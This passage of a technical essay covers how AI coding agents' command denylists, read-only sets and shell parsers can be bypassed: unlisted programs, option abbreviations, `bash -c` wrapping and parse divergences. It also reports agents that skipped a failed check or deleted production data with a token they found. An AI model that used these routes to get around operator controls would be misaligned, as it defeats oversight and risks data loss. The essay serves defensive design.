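1. A language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) reads the command's documentation and proposes operations that the command could perform, with the arguments it would need. The command has to do the job alone, with no pipes or second command.
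2. ShellSieve runs each proposal in a sandbox and checks the result. To test reading, it puts a random token in a file and looks for the token in the output. To test deletion, it creates a file and checks that the file is gone afterwards.
3. If a proposal fails, the model sees the error and tries to repair it, up to five times.

ShellSieve does this for both the commands in a denylist and the programs installed on the machine. The list has a gap if an unlisted program can perform an operation that the list blocks. Every gap has to pass the sandbox test, which makes it hard for the model to report false gaps, though it can still miss real ones.

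The researchers ran this on 1,709 denylists from GitHub, containing 13,332 rules. 1,000 of the lists were for Claude Code (a random sample from more than 24,000 repositories), 136 were for Codex and 573 were for OpenCode. The test machine was a plain installation of Debian Linux. The whole run took three hours and cost $25, so either an operator or an attacker could afford to test a list this way.

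Chen and Lin found that, of the lists that block a given operation at all, 69.0% to 98.6% block it incompletely, depending on the operation. This share stayed above 46% for every operation when they looked at each of the three agents separately, and above 44% when they grouped projects by popularity. The most popular projects did best on four of the seven operations, but only 11 lists came from projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, so this is weak evidence that experienced teams write better lists.

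These rates are a lower bound in one sense, because the model surely missed some commands. But they probably overstate how often authors fail to block what they meant to block. Chen and Lin couldn't ask the authors, so they inferred each author's aim from what the list blocks. They argue that this is reasonable because people keep denylists short and rarely block more than they mean to. Still, they count a rule against `curl`, a program that sends web requests, as an attempt to stop file creation, because `curl` can save what it downloads. The rule's author may have meant only to block network access.

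Neither the `.env` list nor a list that Anthropic wrote has this ambiguity. Anthropic's list names commands that can run arbitrary code, and Claude Code ignores allow rules for those commands in auto mode. Chen and Lin worked out the list's contents by experiment and found 19 entries, including script interpreters, shells and package managers. The list did not include a standard text-processing program that can start a shell. They reported the gap to Anthropic, which was still considering it when they wrote the paper. Anthropic had already said of this mechanism that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

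A command that a denylist misses still has to pass any later checks. Chen and Lin treat the denylist as the main defence because people approve nearly every prompt. That is a fair description of a session where a tired user clicks through prompts, but it fits less well where a classifier reviews unlisted commands. It doesn't fit the payment-service agent at all, because that agent runs under `dontAsk`.

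### Why authors miss commands, and what repair would take

Chen and Lin tested three explanations for the gaps.

One explanation is that people who write denylists don't know the commands they miss. Debian ranks its packages by how widely people install them, and denylists were more likely to miss less popular commands. The pattern was strongest for commands that read, write or create files. The paper is inconsistent about whether the pattern holds for commands that delete files.

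The second explanation was that authors leave out multi-purpose programs because they need them for other things. Programs that perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 denylists, compared with 281 for programs that perform only one. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.006), though the effect is small by the usual conventions. Chen and Lin count this explanation as confirmed, but the result doesn't show that anyone left these programs out on purpose, because a program that performs more operations has more chances to be a gap even if every omission was accidental.

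The third explanation was that the commands' relevant functions are obscure. The researchers tested this with TLDR pages, short community-written summaries of a command's most common uses. If denylist authors were missing obscure functions, gaps should have been more common among commands whose summary doesn't mention the operation. Instead, 40.1% of the commands whose summary mentions it were gaps, against 5.7% of the rest, so Chen and Lin reject the explanation. I think this goes too far, because most commands whose summary doesn't mention deletion can't delete anything, which lowers that group's gap rate regardless of what denylist authors know. If that group is much larger, it could still contain a good share of the gaps. But the result shows that many of the missing commands are easy to find in ordinary documentation.

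Authors who simply don't know the commands could use a longer list that someone else had compiled. It would have to be a lot longer:

| Operation to block fully | Extra commands needed, on average |
|---|---|
| Read a file | 217 |
| Create a file | 98 |
| Write to a file | 97 |
| Delete a file | 54 |
| Copy a file | 39 |
| Change a file's owner or group | 11 |
| Change a file's permissions | 3 |

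Some of these figures probably count several ways of using the same program, because the comparison of single-purpose and multi-purpose programs covers only 144 programs. Either way, someone could realistically finish a list for the last two rows. A list for reading would need about 200 entries even in the best case, and would cover only a plain Debian machine. A developer's laptop has more software, and each new installation can add commands that the list misses.

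A longer denylist also blocks legitimate work. Denying a script interpreter removes one means of deletion, but it also stops every harmless script. This is a particular problem for reading files, which a read-only agent needs to do.

It helps to name what needs protecting instead of the programs that could reach it. In Claude Code, a single rule, `Read(*.env*)`, could replace all six lines of the example. Like the `Read` rules for the payment service, it doesn't apply to files that other programs open themselves. According to Anthropic, it also misses commands that search a whole directory without naming the file. Anthropic recommends the sandbox for rules that must apply to every program.

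The Chen and Lin figures also exclude network access, because testing it would have required simulated servers. The 69.0–98.6% range therefore doesn't measure how often denylists fail to stop an agent from sending data out or changing a remote system. The same reasoning still applies to network access, since many programs can open a connection.

### The same mistake in sudo

System administrators had this problem long before AI agents existed. On Unix-like systems, `sudo` lets a user run commands with the privileges of another account, usually the administrator's. Its configuration file can allow `ALL` commands and then exclude some with an exclamation mark, so an administrator might try to allow everything except shells.

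Arch Linux's copy of the `sudo` manual says that denying specific commands is generally not effective. It calls such restrictions "advisory at best" because the user can give a forbidden program a new name or start it from inside a permitted one, such as a text editor. This advice is at least two decades old. Long (2002), in *the !*, quoted a version of it to the `sudo` mailing list and asked what to do instead.

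A security-hardening rule that ATO Pathways reproduces forbids these exclusions. The rule has no automatic fix, because deleting the exclamation marks wouldn't make the configuration safer. The administrator has to decide which commands the user needs.

Later versions of `sudo` have a setting that checks each program a permitted command tries to start, and another that stops the command from starting any. These settings close off some of the routes through text editors. But according to the manual, checking further programs can't stop someone from reading or writing sensitive files within a shell, because a shell can do that without starting another program.

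The comparison with `sudo` is fair for an agent under prompt injection, because the attacker wants to get around the restrictions and can use the model's knowledge of Unix to do it. It is weaker otherwise, since people may try hard to get around `sudo`, while an agent often isn't trying to get around its restrictions.

The rules for the payment service contain a small version of the same mistake. They allow `kubectl get` for every kind of resource except secrets. It would be safer to allow only the kinds the agent needs, such as pods and deployments.

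### What denylists are still good for

Denylists do stop common accidents, which can be very damaging. Among the reports of file damage where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the data, 40% involved permanent loss, and in 23% the user lost all the affected data.

Two accidents from 2026 show what a denylist can and can't catch. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes an agent that was moving infrastructure for DataTalks.Club. The agent ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything a configuration manages, using an out-of-date record of those resources. This deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots. A rule against `terraform destroy` would very likely have prevented the deletion, because the agent used the obvious command for the job.

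The other accident, at PocketOS, would have been much harder to prevent with a list. An agent whose login didn't work found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume through the hosting provider's API. The volume held the production database and its backups. Whoever wrote the denylist would have had to foresee that particular request or block the agent from sending requests at all. Both companies recovered their data, but only from copies their agents couldn't reach.

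The PocketOS case also shows that an agent may try to get around a block even when no attacker is involved. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, an agent whose deployment failed a preliminary check retried with an option that skips the check. A deny rule prevents an accident only if the blocked agent gives up or asks. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the harness returns an instruction not to work around the block, and it stops the agent after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. It would make sense to treat repeated denylist hits the same way.

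A denylist can also limit an allow rule that is too broad. In Claude Code, a deny rule in any settings file overrides an allow rule in any other, so a company can deny a command for everyone without correcting each person's settings.

In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), the researchers allowed every shell command so that their agents could run analyses without interruption. They then denied the harness's web tools, three shell commands for fetching web content, and reads of several files and folders that hold keys. These deny rules can't block all web access on their own, because an analysis script can open its own connection. The researchers' guide says that the configuration does block all web access, but any guarantee of that would have to come from the sandbox, which they also turned on.

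The same limitation affects the many Claude Code users who have an allow rule for Python or another interpreter. A deny rule for `rm` still applies when the agent types `rm`, but it has no effect on what a Python script does.

A denylist can be complete when the harness controls the full set of options. If a Claude Code rule denies a whole tool, such as `WebFetch`, the harness removes that tool from the model's context, so there is no other spelling for the rule to miss. Denying the shell tool itself closes every gap in this section, but the agent loses everything the shell is useful for. If the shell stays available, denying `WebFetch` closes only one of several routes to the web.

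Some newer systems define rules by the effects of an action, which is what rule authors wanted to express. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) sets out 28 rules, and a model judges whether a proposed action falls under each one. By default, "permanent-deletion" blocks an action, "change-production-state" requires approval, and "read-only-inspection" allows it. A rule's author doesn't have to know 54 more ways to delete a file, but the model does have to recognise them. Unlike a text match, the model can misjudge even a well-known command.

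## Deciding which commands only read

Any rule that lets an agent read, whether it names commands or effects, needs a way to tell which commands only read. The program's name alone is not enough to tell. `sort`, which puts lines of text in order, can also overwrite an existing file with its result, and `find`, which searches for files, can delete everything it finds.

### How a read turns into a write

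An option can tell a program to write to a file, delete something or start another program. Some arguments are themselves small programs. For example, `sed`, which edits text line by line, takes a script that can write files or run commands.

Whether a command only reads can also depend on its subcommand. `git`, which records the history of a project's files, shows that history with `git log` and sends it to a server with `git push`. Even a single subcommand can either read or write, depending on its arguments. The research harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) runs 13 commands without a prompt because it counts them as read-only, including `git branch`. On its own, `git branch` lists a project's branches (parallel lines of work), but adding a name creates a new branch.

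Configuration can change what a command does without changing its text. A git repository's settings can name programs for git to start when it compares or filters files, and its hooks are scripts that git runs at set points. An attacker who controls the settings or hooks can make a seemingly read-only command run code. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) found that when Codex started in an untrusted folder, its own check of the repository's status could run a program named in the repository's settings before the model had proposed anything. Isolating the check from those settings prevented this in Li's tests.

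What a build tool such as `make` does depends almost entirely on information outside the command. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean`, which deletes whatever the project's Makefile specifies. That could be a folder of build products in one project and the source code with its whole git history in another. Because the command is the same in both, no list of safe options for `make` could distinguish them.

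A command can also affect later commands without changing any files. The test tasks in *AuthorityLens* (2026) include removing an alias (a short name for a longer command) from a running shell and changing which program the shell starts for a name it has already looked up. If a harness keeps one shell open between calls, a later command that looks harmless may then run something else.

But some commands that people usually treat as reads also write a little. `git status` can refresh the index, the file git uses to track the project's files. Li's read-only policy forbids any lasting change to a file, so Li had to make an exception for the index. Most operators would probably want the same exception.

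### Claude Code's read-only set

As of late 2026, Claude Code treats a built-in set of commands as read-only and runs them without a permission prompt in every mode. According to Anthropic, the set includes commands that print text (`cat`, `head`, `tail` and `echo`), search (`grep` and `find`), list, measure or compare files (`ls`, `stat`, `du`, `wc` and `diff`) and show or change the current directory (`pwd` and `cd`), along with `which` and read-only forms of `git`. An operator can't edit the set but can override it for a particular command with an ask or deny rule. In auto mode, the classifier may still review some of these commands.

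Claude Code checks a command's arguments as well as its name. It prompts for approval before running `find` with an action that deletes files, writes files or runs commands, such as `-delete`, `-fprint` or `-exec`. Even the allow rule `Bash(find *)` doesn't remove this prompt. To avoid it, the operator has to add a rule for the exact command, such as `Bash(find build -type f -delete)`. This doesn't work for a command that contains a `*`, because Claude Code would treat the rule as a pattern.

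The shell expands unquoted wildcards after the harness has checked the command. Given `wc -l *.py`, the shell replaces `*.py` with the names of the matching files before it starts `wc`. File names can begin with a hyphen, and most programs treat a word that begins with a hyphen as an option, so someone who can add a file to the folder may be able to add an option to the command. Claude Code accepts unquoted wildcards for `ls` and `wc` because none of their options can write or run anything. It asks the user for approval when a command with more dangerous options, such as `find`, `sort`, `sed` or `git`, contains an unquoted wildcard.

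Claude Code also prompts when a command line changes into a different directory and then runs `git`, although it would allow either step alone. Git could run hooks from the new directory, which may be less trustworthy than the one where the session started. Claude Code doesn't prompt if the `cd` leads back to the current directory.

Several other checks apply to commands that would otherwise count as read-only. Claude Code prompts for:

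- `ps`, which lists running programs, if an argument could make it print their environment variables.
- `docker`, if an option points it at a different Docker service.
- `file`, which identifies file types, if an option makes it open further files.
- A command that sets certain shell variables, such as `PATH`, which determines where the shell looks for programs.
- A command that Claude Code can't fully parse, or one longer than 10,000 characters.

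The `ps` check mainly protects private data rather than preventing writes, since environment variables often contain passwords and keys. The rest of the set mostly doesn't protect private data.

Under `dontAsk`, the payment-service agent can therefore search its folder with `find`, but it can't delete what it finds.

### Refusing dangerous options or admitting harmless ones

A harness can check options against a list of dangerous ones or a list of harmless ones. Let A be the set of options in a command, R the options that the harness refuses and H the options that it admits:

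- The first method runs the command if A ∩ R is empty.
- The second method runs the command if every option in A is also in H.

If a command has an unclassified option, the first method runs the command, and the second refuses it or asks for approval. Within a single program, the first method therefore has the same weakness as a denylist.

The first method must also recognise every spelling of a refused option. Many Unix programs accept shortened forms of long options, and many let several one-letter options share a hyphen. According to OSV's *GHSA-3c6h-g97w-fg78*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, the open-source agent OpenClaw compared refused options as exact strings, so a shortened form could get past the check until version 2026.2.23. OpenClaw's documented rule is now to refuse every unknown long option and every ambiguous abbreviation.

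After a more serious failure, Claude Code switched from listing the options it refuses to listing the ones it allows. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), a vulnerability record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes errors in how Claude Code parsed shell text and short options. These errors let commands that could run arbitrary code pass the read-only check. To exploit them reliably, an attacker had to get untrusted text into the agent's context, as in a prompt injection. The record rates the severity at 8.7 out of 10 on the newer of two scales and 9.8 on the older. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.93 by switching to the list of allowed options.

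A checker that admits only known options must still parse them correctly. If it wrongly treats an option as taking a value, it will skip the next word as that value, while the program reads it as a file name or another option. Li built a checker called ShellPlan, which admits only listed options for 20 common programs, and tested whether it correctly identified which of 1,213 options take a value. An early version was wrong about nine of them, and the final version about none.

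Some tools mix the two methods. The library described in Docs.rs' *Module command_safety*, which follows patterns from Codex, admits a short list of `git` subcommands but checks `find` against refused options, such as `-delete` and `-exec`. This makes sense for `find` because it has dozens of harmless tests and only a few dangerous actions, though more than people tend to remember. Anthropic's examples of dangerous options also include `-rm`, `-fprint` and one that reads the paths to search from a file.

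Li tested how well eight coding agents check command arguments. The test policy allowed 18 programs for inspecting files and systems, six `git` subcommands, and limited use of `find` and `sed`. Li then assembled 55 commands that use only these programs but write a file or start another program through their arguments, and ran each one in a container to confirm the effect. All eight agents allowed some of these commands, from 9 for Continue to 47 for Qwen Code. Mistral Vibe allowed 20 despite having hand-written checks for 15 programs.

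Not all of these are bugs. A Codex prefix rule ignores everything after the prefix by design, so an operator who allows `sort` has allowed all of its options. Still, an operator can't make these agents read-only just by limiting them to programs that sound harmless. Li excluded closed-source products whose terms forbid automated benchmarking, and there is no figure for Claude Code.

An early version of ShellPlan without argument specifications allowed 32 of the 55 commands, while the finished version allowed none. ShellPlan uses a mode built into `sed` to reject scripts that would write files or run commands. For `git`, it also inspects the settings of the repository and of every repository nested inside it, and continues only if every setting is on a list of harmless ones. Li tried 85 of these settings with nine `git` subcommands each, and none of the 765 runs started an unexpected program.

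### A specification for `kubectl get`

The rules for the payment service allow `kubectl get` with any options and any kind of resource except secrets. A specification can be much narrower:

```text
command:   kubectl get
kind:      pods, deployments or events     (the first word after "get")
names:     at most five                    (any further words)
options without a value:
  --show-labels
options with a value:
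  -n, --namespace    payments
  -l, --selector     any text
  -o, --output       wide or name
anything else:       refuse
```

The checker first separates the options from the other words, using the specification to tell which options take a value. It looks up each option and checks its value. It then checks that the first remaining word is an admitted kind and that no more than five names follow. These are the results for four commands:

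| Command | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `kubectl get pods -n payments -o wide` | Admit | The specification covers every word |
| `kubectl get secrets -n payments` | Refuse | `secrets` is not an admitted kind |
| `kubectl get pods -n payments --context staging` | Refuse | `--context` is not listed, and here it would select a different cluster |
| `kubectl get pods -n payments --sort-by=.metadata.creationTimestamp` | Refuse | `--sort-by` is not listed, although it is harmless |

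The earlier rule file blocks the second command but would allow the other three. The specification also blocks requests for secrets that the deny rule would miss, because the kind must exactly match one of three words.

The third command is fairly mild, but the same line of the specification also blocks more harmful ones. For example, `kubectl` has an option that loads a different configuration file, which can name a program for `kubectl` to run when it logs in. The specification blocks this option even if its author didn't know the option existed. It still relies on the normal configuration file being trustworthy.

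The list of output formats is short because the longer formats print a pod's full record, which can include passwords set as environment variables. `kubectl describe` can also reveal these passwords and would need its own specification.

The fourth refusal is simply a mistake in the specification. An operator who saw it in the logs could add `--sort-by` in a minute.

To enforce this in Claude Code, the operator can write a hook (unrelated to git's hooks), a program that receives each tool call before it runs and can refuse it. The operator can keep the allow rule and have the hook refuse anything that fails the specification, including any line with more than one command. A Codex prefix rule can restrict the kind but can't check the options that follow it.

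### Deriving specifications from manuals and test runs

People write most specifications by hand. In Docs.rs' *safe-chains 0.51.0*, a tool that approves safe commands for coding agents, the entry for the checksum program `b2sum` lists 15 spellings of options that take no value and two of an option that takes one. That is manageable for one small program, but covering many commands takes a lot of work. For *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025), two graduate students spent 80 person-hours recording just the argument types of 120 commands, without describing what any of the options do.

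Caruca automates both parts of the work:

1. A language model reads a command's manual and writes down its options, the values they take and the order of its arguments.
2. Caruca generates many valid commands from this description, by default with up to four options each. It pairs them with different situations, such as a path that leads to a file, a folder or nothing.
3. It runs each command in a sandbox and records the file operations.
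4. It works out from the records what the command requires and which files it creates, changes or deletes.

The model described 116 of the 120 commands perfectly. The researchers compared the finished specifications for 60 commands with hand-written ones and found 59 correct. The specification for `git` was wrong because Caruca doesn't generate the populated repository that `git` needs.

How a harness uses the model's descriptions matters when they are incomplete. One of the four imperfect descriptions left out three options of `sort`, including one that names a program for compressing temporary files. A harness that allows only options known to be harmless would block that option, but one that blocks only options known to be dangerous would let it through, and `sort` would start the program.

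Caruca's results can't be used directly as a read-only list. Caruca is meant to help other tools speed up scripts and find bugs in them, and its "side-effectful" category leaves out some commands that change files. For example, it classes `cp` as having no side effects because `cp` writes only to a path named in its arguments. A read-only check would have to use Caruca's detailed record of changed files instead. Caruca also ignores environment variables and traces only activity related to files, so it could miss an option that changes a remote system. `kubectl` would be even harder than `git` because it needs a whole cluster to respond to it.

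The method is practical for simpler programs, though. With at most two options per command, Caruca would finish 103 of the 120 commands within an hour each and all but one within a day. That limit covers most real use, since of about 665,000 commands from scripts on GitHub, 64.7% had no options, 29.0% had one and 5.9% had two. Agents may use more options, but this suggests that a short list of allowed options can cover much of what they run.

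*The Command Line GUIde* (2025) also uses a model to turn manuals into descriptions of valid options, in this case to build graphical menus. Its evaluation covers 20 common commands. Without test runs, such a description lists the options a command accepts, but shows whether they write anything only as far as the manual explains it.

### Classifying commands by their effects

Other researchers have tried to classify each command as it arrives, without a full specification for every program. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts commands into classes that range from reading data to destroying it. It scores a command's meaning by starting with the base risk of its class and adding to it for certain options, targets and combinations, up to a maximum of 1. It then takes a weighted sum of this score and three others, for the paths the command touches, known dangerous patterns and the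 command's structure. CARE runs commands with a low total, refuses those with a high total and sends most of those in between to a language model.

On 549 test commands, CARE caught 167 of the 220 dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 3 of the 329 safe ones. A language model used alone to judge every command caught 148 and wrongly blocked 37. Much of CARE's detection depends on the classes. In the version without a language model, removing the score for a command's meaning cut the detection rate from 75.9% to 42.3%.

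CARE did worse on the problem that matters most here, which is ordinary programs that people can misuse, often through their normal options. GTFOBins is a public catalogue of such programs. On 69 of its entries, mixed with 69 safe commands, CARE's F1 score was 68.9%, down from 85.6% on the main test. (F1 combines the share of dangerous commands caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) The language model alone scored 83.6% on the same commands.

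The test also labels commands "dangerous" or "safe", not by whether they only read. It counts installing a project's software packages as safe, though this writes many files. CARE could be a useful extra check for an agent that is allowed to make changes, but its detection rate and 0.9% false alarm rate don't measure how well it would keep an agent read-only.

Wu and colleagues run each command in a copy of the workspace first and have a model judge what it did, so they don't have to predict its effects. In their tests, this greatly reduced harm from hidden code and produced few false alarms. Each of their 102 dangerous tasks has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool behind it, and their system blocked the command in only 1.0% of the twins. Approvers that saw only the text tended to block both versions or neither, since the text was identical.

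A trial run must happen without network access, because restoring the workspace can't undo a change on a remote server. That suits `make` and project scripts, but `kubectl get` would fail to connect. For the payment service, a written specification is more useful.

### What strict specifications cost

Li tested how often the agents' checkers stopped useful reads, using 161 read-only commands and 316 others. Seven of the eight agents ran under comparable policies:

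| Checker | Read-only commands refused or sent for approval | Other commands allowed, out of 316 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 1.9% | 53 |
| Roo Code | 2.5% | 12 |
| OpenCode | 2.5% | 48 |
| Gemini CLI | 3.7% | 39 |
| Continue | 11.2% | 18 |
| Mistral Vibe | 17.4% | 2 |
| Codex | 23.0% | 2 |
| ShellPlan | 7.5% | 0 |

Among the existing agents, the checkers that blocked few read-only commands allowed at least 12 commands that weren't read-only. ShellPlan made fewer errors of both kinds than Mistral Vibe and Codex, so some of those two agents' refusals seem to come from coarse checks rather than strictness. But Li designed both ShellPlan and the test, so the results may favor ShellPlan.

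Refusals of read-only commands look like a bigger problem in recorded sessions from real coding agents. ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only commands in one set of sessions and none of 108 in another. Every command in the second set began by changing directory, which ShellPlan doesn't support. This and one missing program, `nl`, which numbers lines, accounted for 90% of all the refusals. Both would be fairly easy to add, but finding these gaps required looking at how agents actually work. The security result held up well. Of the 348 commands ShellPlan admitted, five refreshed git's index and the rest changed no files.

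Refusing a command does less harm when the agent can find another way to do the task. With ShellPlan, six frontier models completed 56 of 60 harmless tasks, compared with all 60 without it. Four smaller models completed 18 of 40, compared with 33 without it. Some tasks deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan rejects, so these figures probably overstate how much it would hinder normal work, but an operator can expect more failures with a small model.

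Some refusals can confuse an agent. In strict mode, OpenClaw rejects the most common form of `grep` search, where the pattern is a plain word, because its check can't distinguish the pattern from a file name. The agent has to put `-e` before the pattern, and an error message with this instruction would save it several attempts.

Specifications also need upkeep. Claude Code's full check on `ps` arrived only in version 2.1.290, long after the move to admitted options. Docs.rs' *safe-chains 0.167.0* has an entry for Codex itself, which warns that the program's commands change frequently. Some Codex subcommands only read, while others change files. Under a strict specification, a new option does little harm because the harness refuses it until someone adds it. A change in what an admitted option does is more dangerous because the old entry still allows it. An operator can limit this risk by keeping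 the agent on a set version of `kubectl` and reviewing the specification before each upgrade.

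## Chained and nested commands

Mak and colleagues found that agents usually combine several commands in one shell call. A chained command is one line of shell text that runs several commands, whether one after another, piped together or nested. A harness has to identify the commands in such a line before it can apply its rules to them.

### What the shell does before anything runs

The Open Group (2024) publishes the standard that sets out how a Unix shell processes its input. Bash, the usual shell on Linux, follows much the same steps, according to GNU's *Shell Operation*. Suppose the agent wants to save today's log entries:

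```bash
kubectl logs payments-1 | grep "$(date +%F)" > today.txt
```

1. Bash reads the text.
2. It breaks the text into words and operators. The operators here are `|` and `>`.
3. It groups these into commands, in this case `kubectl logs` and `grep`, joined by a pipe.
4. It expands the words of each command. Here it runs a third command, `date +%F`, and puts the output (today's date) where the `$(...)` was.
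5. It sets up redirections. It opens `today.txt`, creating the file if necessary and emptying it if it already exists.
6. It starts the programs.
7. It usually waits for them to finish.

The harness received one line of text, but the shell ran three programs and wrote to a file. `grep` has no option for writing files, so checking its options against a specification would not have prevented the write. The shell also empties the file before `grep` starts, so the previous contents are lost even if the search finds nothing.

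In step 4, the shell first replaces variables with their values and nested commands with their output, and splits any unquoted results into separate words. It then replaces wildcards with matching file names, and finally removes the quotation marks. The program can therefore receive different words from the ones in the command's text. For example, `cat $REPORT` prints whichever file `$REPORT` refers to when the command runs, and the text doesn't show which file that is.

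Earlier commands can also change how the shell reads later ones. The standard requires the shell to run each complete command before it parses the next, so one line can define an alias that changes the meaning of the line after it.

Li gives a formal definition of the usual kind of checker, which all eight agents in that study had. For a line s, a gate G decides

δ(s) = rules(parse(s)),

where parse is the gate's own parser and δ(s) is allow, ask or deny. If the answer is allow, the gate sends the shell the original text s, not the result of parse(s), and the shell parses s again. Let cmds(s) be the commands that Bash finds. A parse divergence occurs when parse(s) and cmds(s) differ and, because of the difference, the gate allows something the policy forbids. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses has a name for this type of error, "Interpretation Conflict", which VulnCheck's *Roo-Code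 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Parser Word-Boundary Mismatch* applies to one case.

Even with a perfect parser, the checker must decide what to do about a variable whose value it doesn't know, because cmds(s) contains the words before expansion.

### The constructs a checker has to handle

- **Separators.** `;` runs the next command when the previous one finishes. `&&` runs it only if the previous one succeeded, and `||` only if it failed.
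- **Pipes.** `|` feeds the output of one command into the next. Bash's `|&` also passes on error messages.
- **Background jobs.** `&` starts the command before it and moves on without waiting, so it separates commands too.
- **Newlines.** A newline normally ends a command, but a backslash directly before it joins the two lines.
- **Command substitution.** `$(...)` runs the commands inside and puts their output into the line. It still works inside double quotes, though not inside single quotes.
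- **Subshells.** Parentheses run a group of commands in a separate shell environment, so changes to variables there don't last.
- **Loops and conditionals.** `for`, `while` and `if` contain lists of commands that may run many times or not at all.
- **Redirections.** `>` writes output to a file, `>>` adds to the end of one, and `<` reads input from one.
- **Wrappers.** Programs such as `timeout` run another command, as in `timeout 30 kubectl get pods`.

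Wrappers differ from the other cases because they aren't part of the shell's grammar. A correct shell parser finds only one command in the `timeout` example, and detecting the second requires knowing that `timeout` runs another command. The same is true when a command starts a second shell and passes it a script as an argument.

### How Codex and Claude Code take a line apart

Codex interprets a small part of the shell language and leaves the rest alone. OpenAI describes the procedure for calls that hand a script to `bash`, `zsh` or `sh`:

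1. Codex parses the script with tree-sitter, a library that turns program text into a syntax tree.
2. It checks whether the script consists only of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`.
3. If so, it splits the script and compares each command with the rules. The strictest result applies to the whole line.
4. If the script contains anything else, such as a redirection, substitution, variable, wildcard or loop, Codex doesn't split it. It compares the rules with a single command whose first word is `bash` and whose last argument is the entire script.

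The command in step 4 begins with `bash`, so neither an allow rule for `kubectl get` nor a rule forbidding `kubectl delete` can match it. This matters little while the sandbox keeps unlisted commands away from the cluster. But if an operator opened the sandbox's network and relied on the forbidden rules to stop changes, a `kubectl delete` run through `bash` would get past them. For the same reason, nobody should write an allow rule for `bash` itself.

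Claude Code tries to interpret more of the language. From Anthropic's description, its checks amount to this:

1. If Claude Code can't fully parse the line, or the line is longer than 10,000 characters, it asks for approval.
2. It splits the line at seven separators: `&&`, `||`, `;`, `|`, `|&`, `&` and newlines.
3. It removes known wrappers from each part.
4. It compares deny and ask rules with every part, including commands inside subshells, substitutions and loops. One match is enough to refuse the line or prompt for it.
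5. It requires every part to be allowed, either by a rule or because it is a built-in read-only command.
6. It checks the files named in redirections as if the agent were reading or editing them directly.

OpenAI gives the example `git add . && rm -rf /`, which stages changes in git and then tries to delete everything on the machine. Suppose an operator has allowed `git add` and has no rule for `rm`. The line contains only plain words and a permitted shell operator, `&&`, so Codex splits it into two commands. The first matches the allow rule but the second doesn't, so none of the line runs automatically. Claude Code splits the line at the same place, finds that `rm` is neither allowed nor read-only, and asks for approval or, under `dontAsk`, refuses. A filter that checked only the start of the line would have approved the whole line.

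A harmless pipeline shows more of the difference. These are three ways for the payment-service agent to get the latest errors:

```bash
# A: print them
kubectl logs payments-1 | grep ERROR | tail -n 20
# B: print them, discarding kubectl's own error messages
kubectl logs payments-1 2>/dev/null | grep ERROR | tail -n 20
# C: save them
kubectl logs payments-1 | grep ERROR | tail -n 20 > errors.txt
```

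With the two rule files from earlier, the outcomes are:

| Line | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| A | Runs it, because a rule covers `kubectl logs`, and `grep` and `tail` are built-in read-only commands | Splits it, finds no rule for `grep` or `tail`, and keeps the line in the sandbox, where `kubectl` can't reach the cluster |
| B | Runs it, because output sent to `/dev/null` disappears and needs no check | Doesn't split it, and keeps it in the sandbox |
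| C | Refuses, because no rule lets the agent write `errors.txt` | Doesn't split it, and keeps it in the sandbox |

Both harnesses prevent the write in line C, but Codex also blocks two useful reads. The operator could fix line A by adding allow rules for `grep` and `tail`. Every part would then match an allow rule, and the whole pipeline would run outside the sandbox. The risk is fairly small for these two programs because neither has an option for writing files. Allowing `sort` would be much riskier because it has one. Line B would fail even with the extra rules, so the agent has to leave out `2>/dev/null`, which models routinely add.

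Codex's approach leaves less room for parsing mistakes because it only has to parse plain words and four operators. Claude Code handles more of the commands agents write, but it has to parse much more of the shell language correctly.

### Wrappers and redirections in more detail

Claude Code removes `timeout`, `time`, `nice`, `nohup`, `stdbuf` and a few similar shell keywords before checking a command against its permission rules. It also removes `xargs`, which turns its input into arguments for another command, but only when `xargs` has no options of its own. The list is fixed and leaves out programs that run a command in a prepared environment, such as `npx`, `devbox run` and `docker exec`. An allow rule for `devbox run` therefore covers anything that follows `run`. Anthropic recommends including the inner command in the rule, as in `Bash(devbox run npm test)`. A prefix rule never automatically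 approves commands that use certain other wrappers, including `watch` and `flock`.

Claude Code's deny rules don't apply to a command inside text passed to a second shell as an argument, as in `bash -c "..."`. The CARE checker removes the outer shell call before parsing, and Liu and colleagues report that this works for several shells. It doesn't fully cover BusyBox, a compact set of Unix tools common in containers, because BusyBox's built-in commands sometimes behave differently. A checker that assumes Bash may also misread a line on a machine where `sh` is another program. For the payment service, a call that starts a second shell matches no allow rule, so `dontAsk` refuses it whatever the inner command is.

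Claude Code checks output redirections against its rules for editing files, so an allow rule for the command doesn't cover the file it writes to. If the target contains a wildcard or starts with `~`, which stands for the user's home directory, Claude Code asks for approval because the shell will expand the target into a different path. It also asks when a line changes directory first and it can't determine where the file would end up.

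Claude Code extended these checks to input redirections in version 2.1.257 and to the files that `tee` writes in version 2.1.269. `tee` copies its input to a file as well as to the screen, so it works like an output redirection without the operator. Other agents check less. Li found that Roo Code, OpenCode, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code did not guard against output redirections. This is a serious gap for a read-only agent, because almost any command that prints text can then overwrite a file.

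### How often checkers get it wrong

The security company Adversa AI found that rewritten shell commands could get past a denylist of 30 text patterns in the agent Hermes. To learn how common the problem was, it surveyed eleven popular open-source agents in mid-2026. According to SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks*, ten of the eleven had the weakness, which Adversa named GuardFall. The exception was Continue, whose checker allowed none of Adversa's 21 bypass attempts to run without approval.

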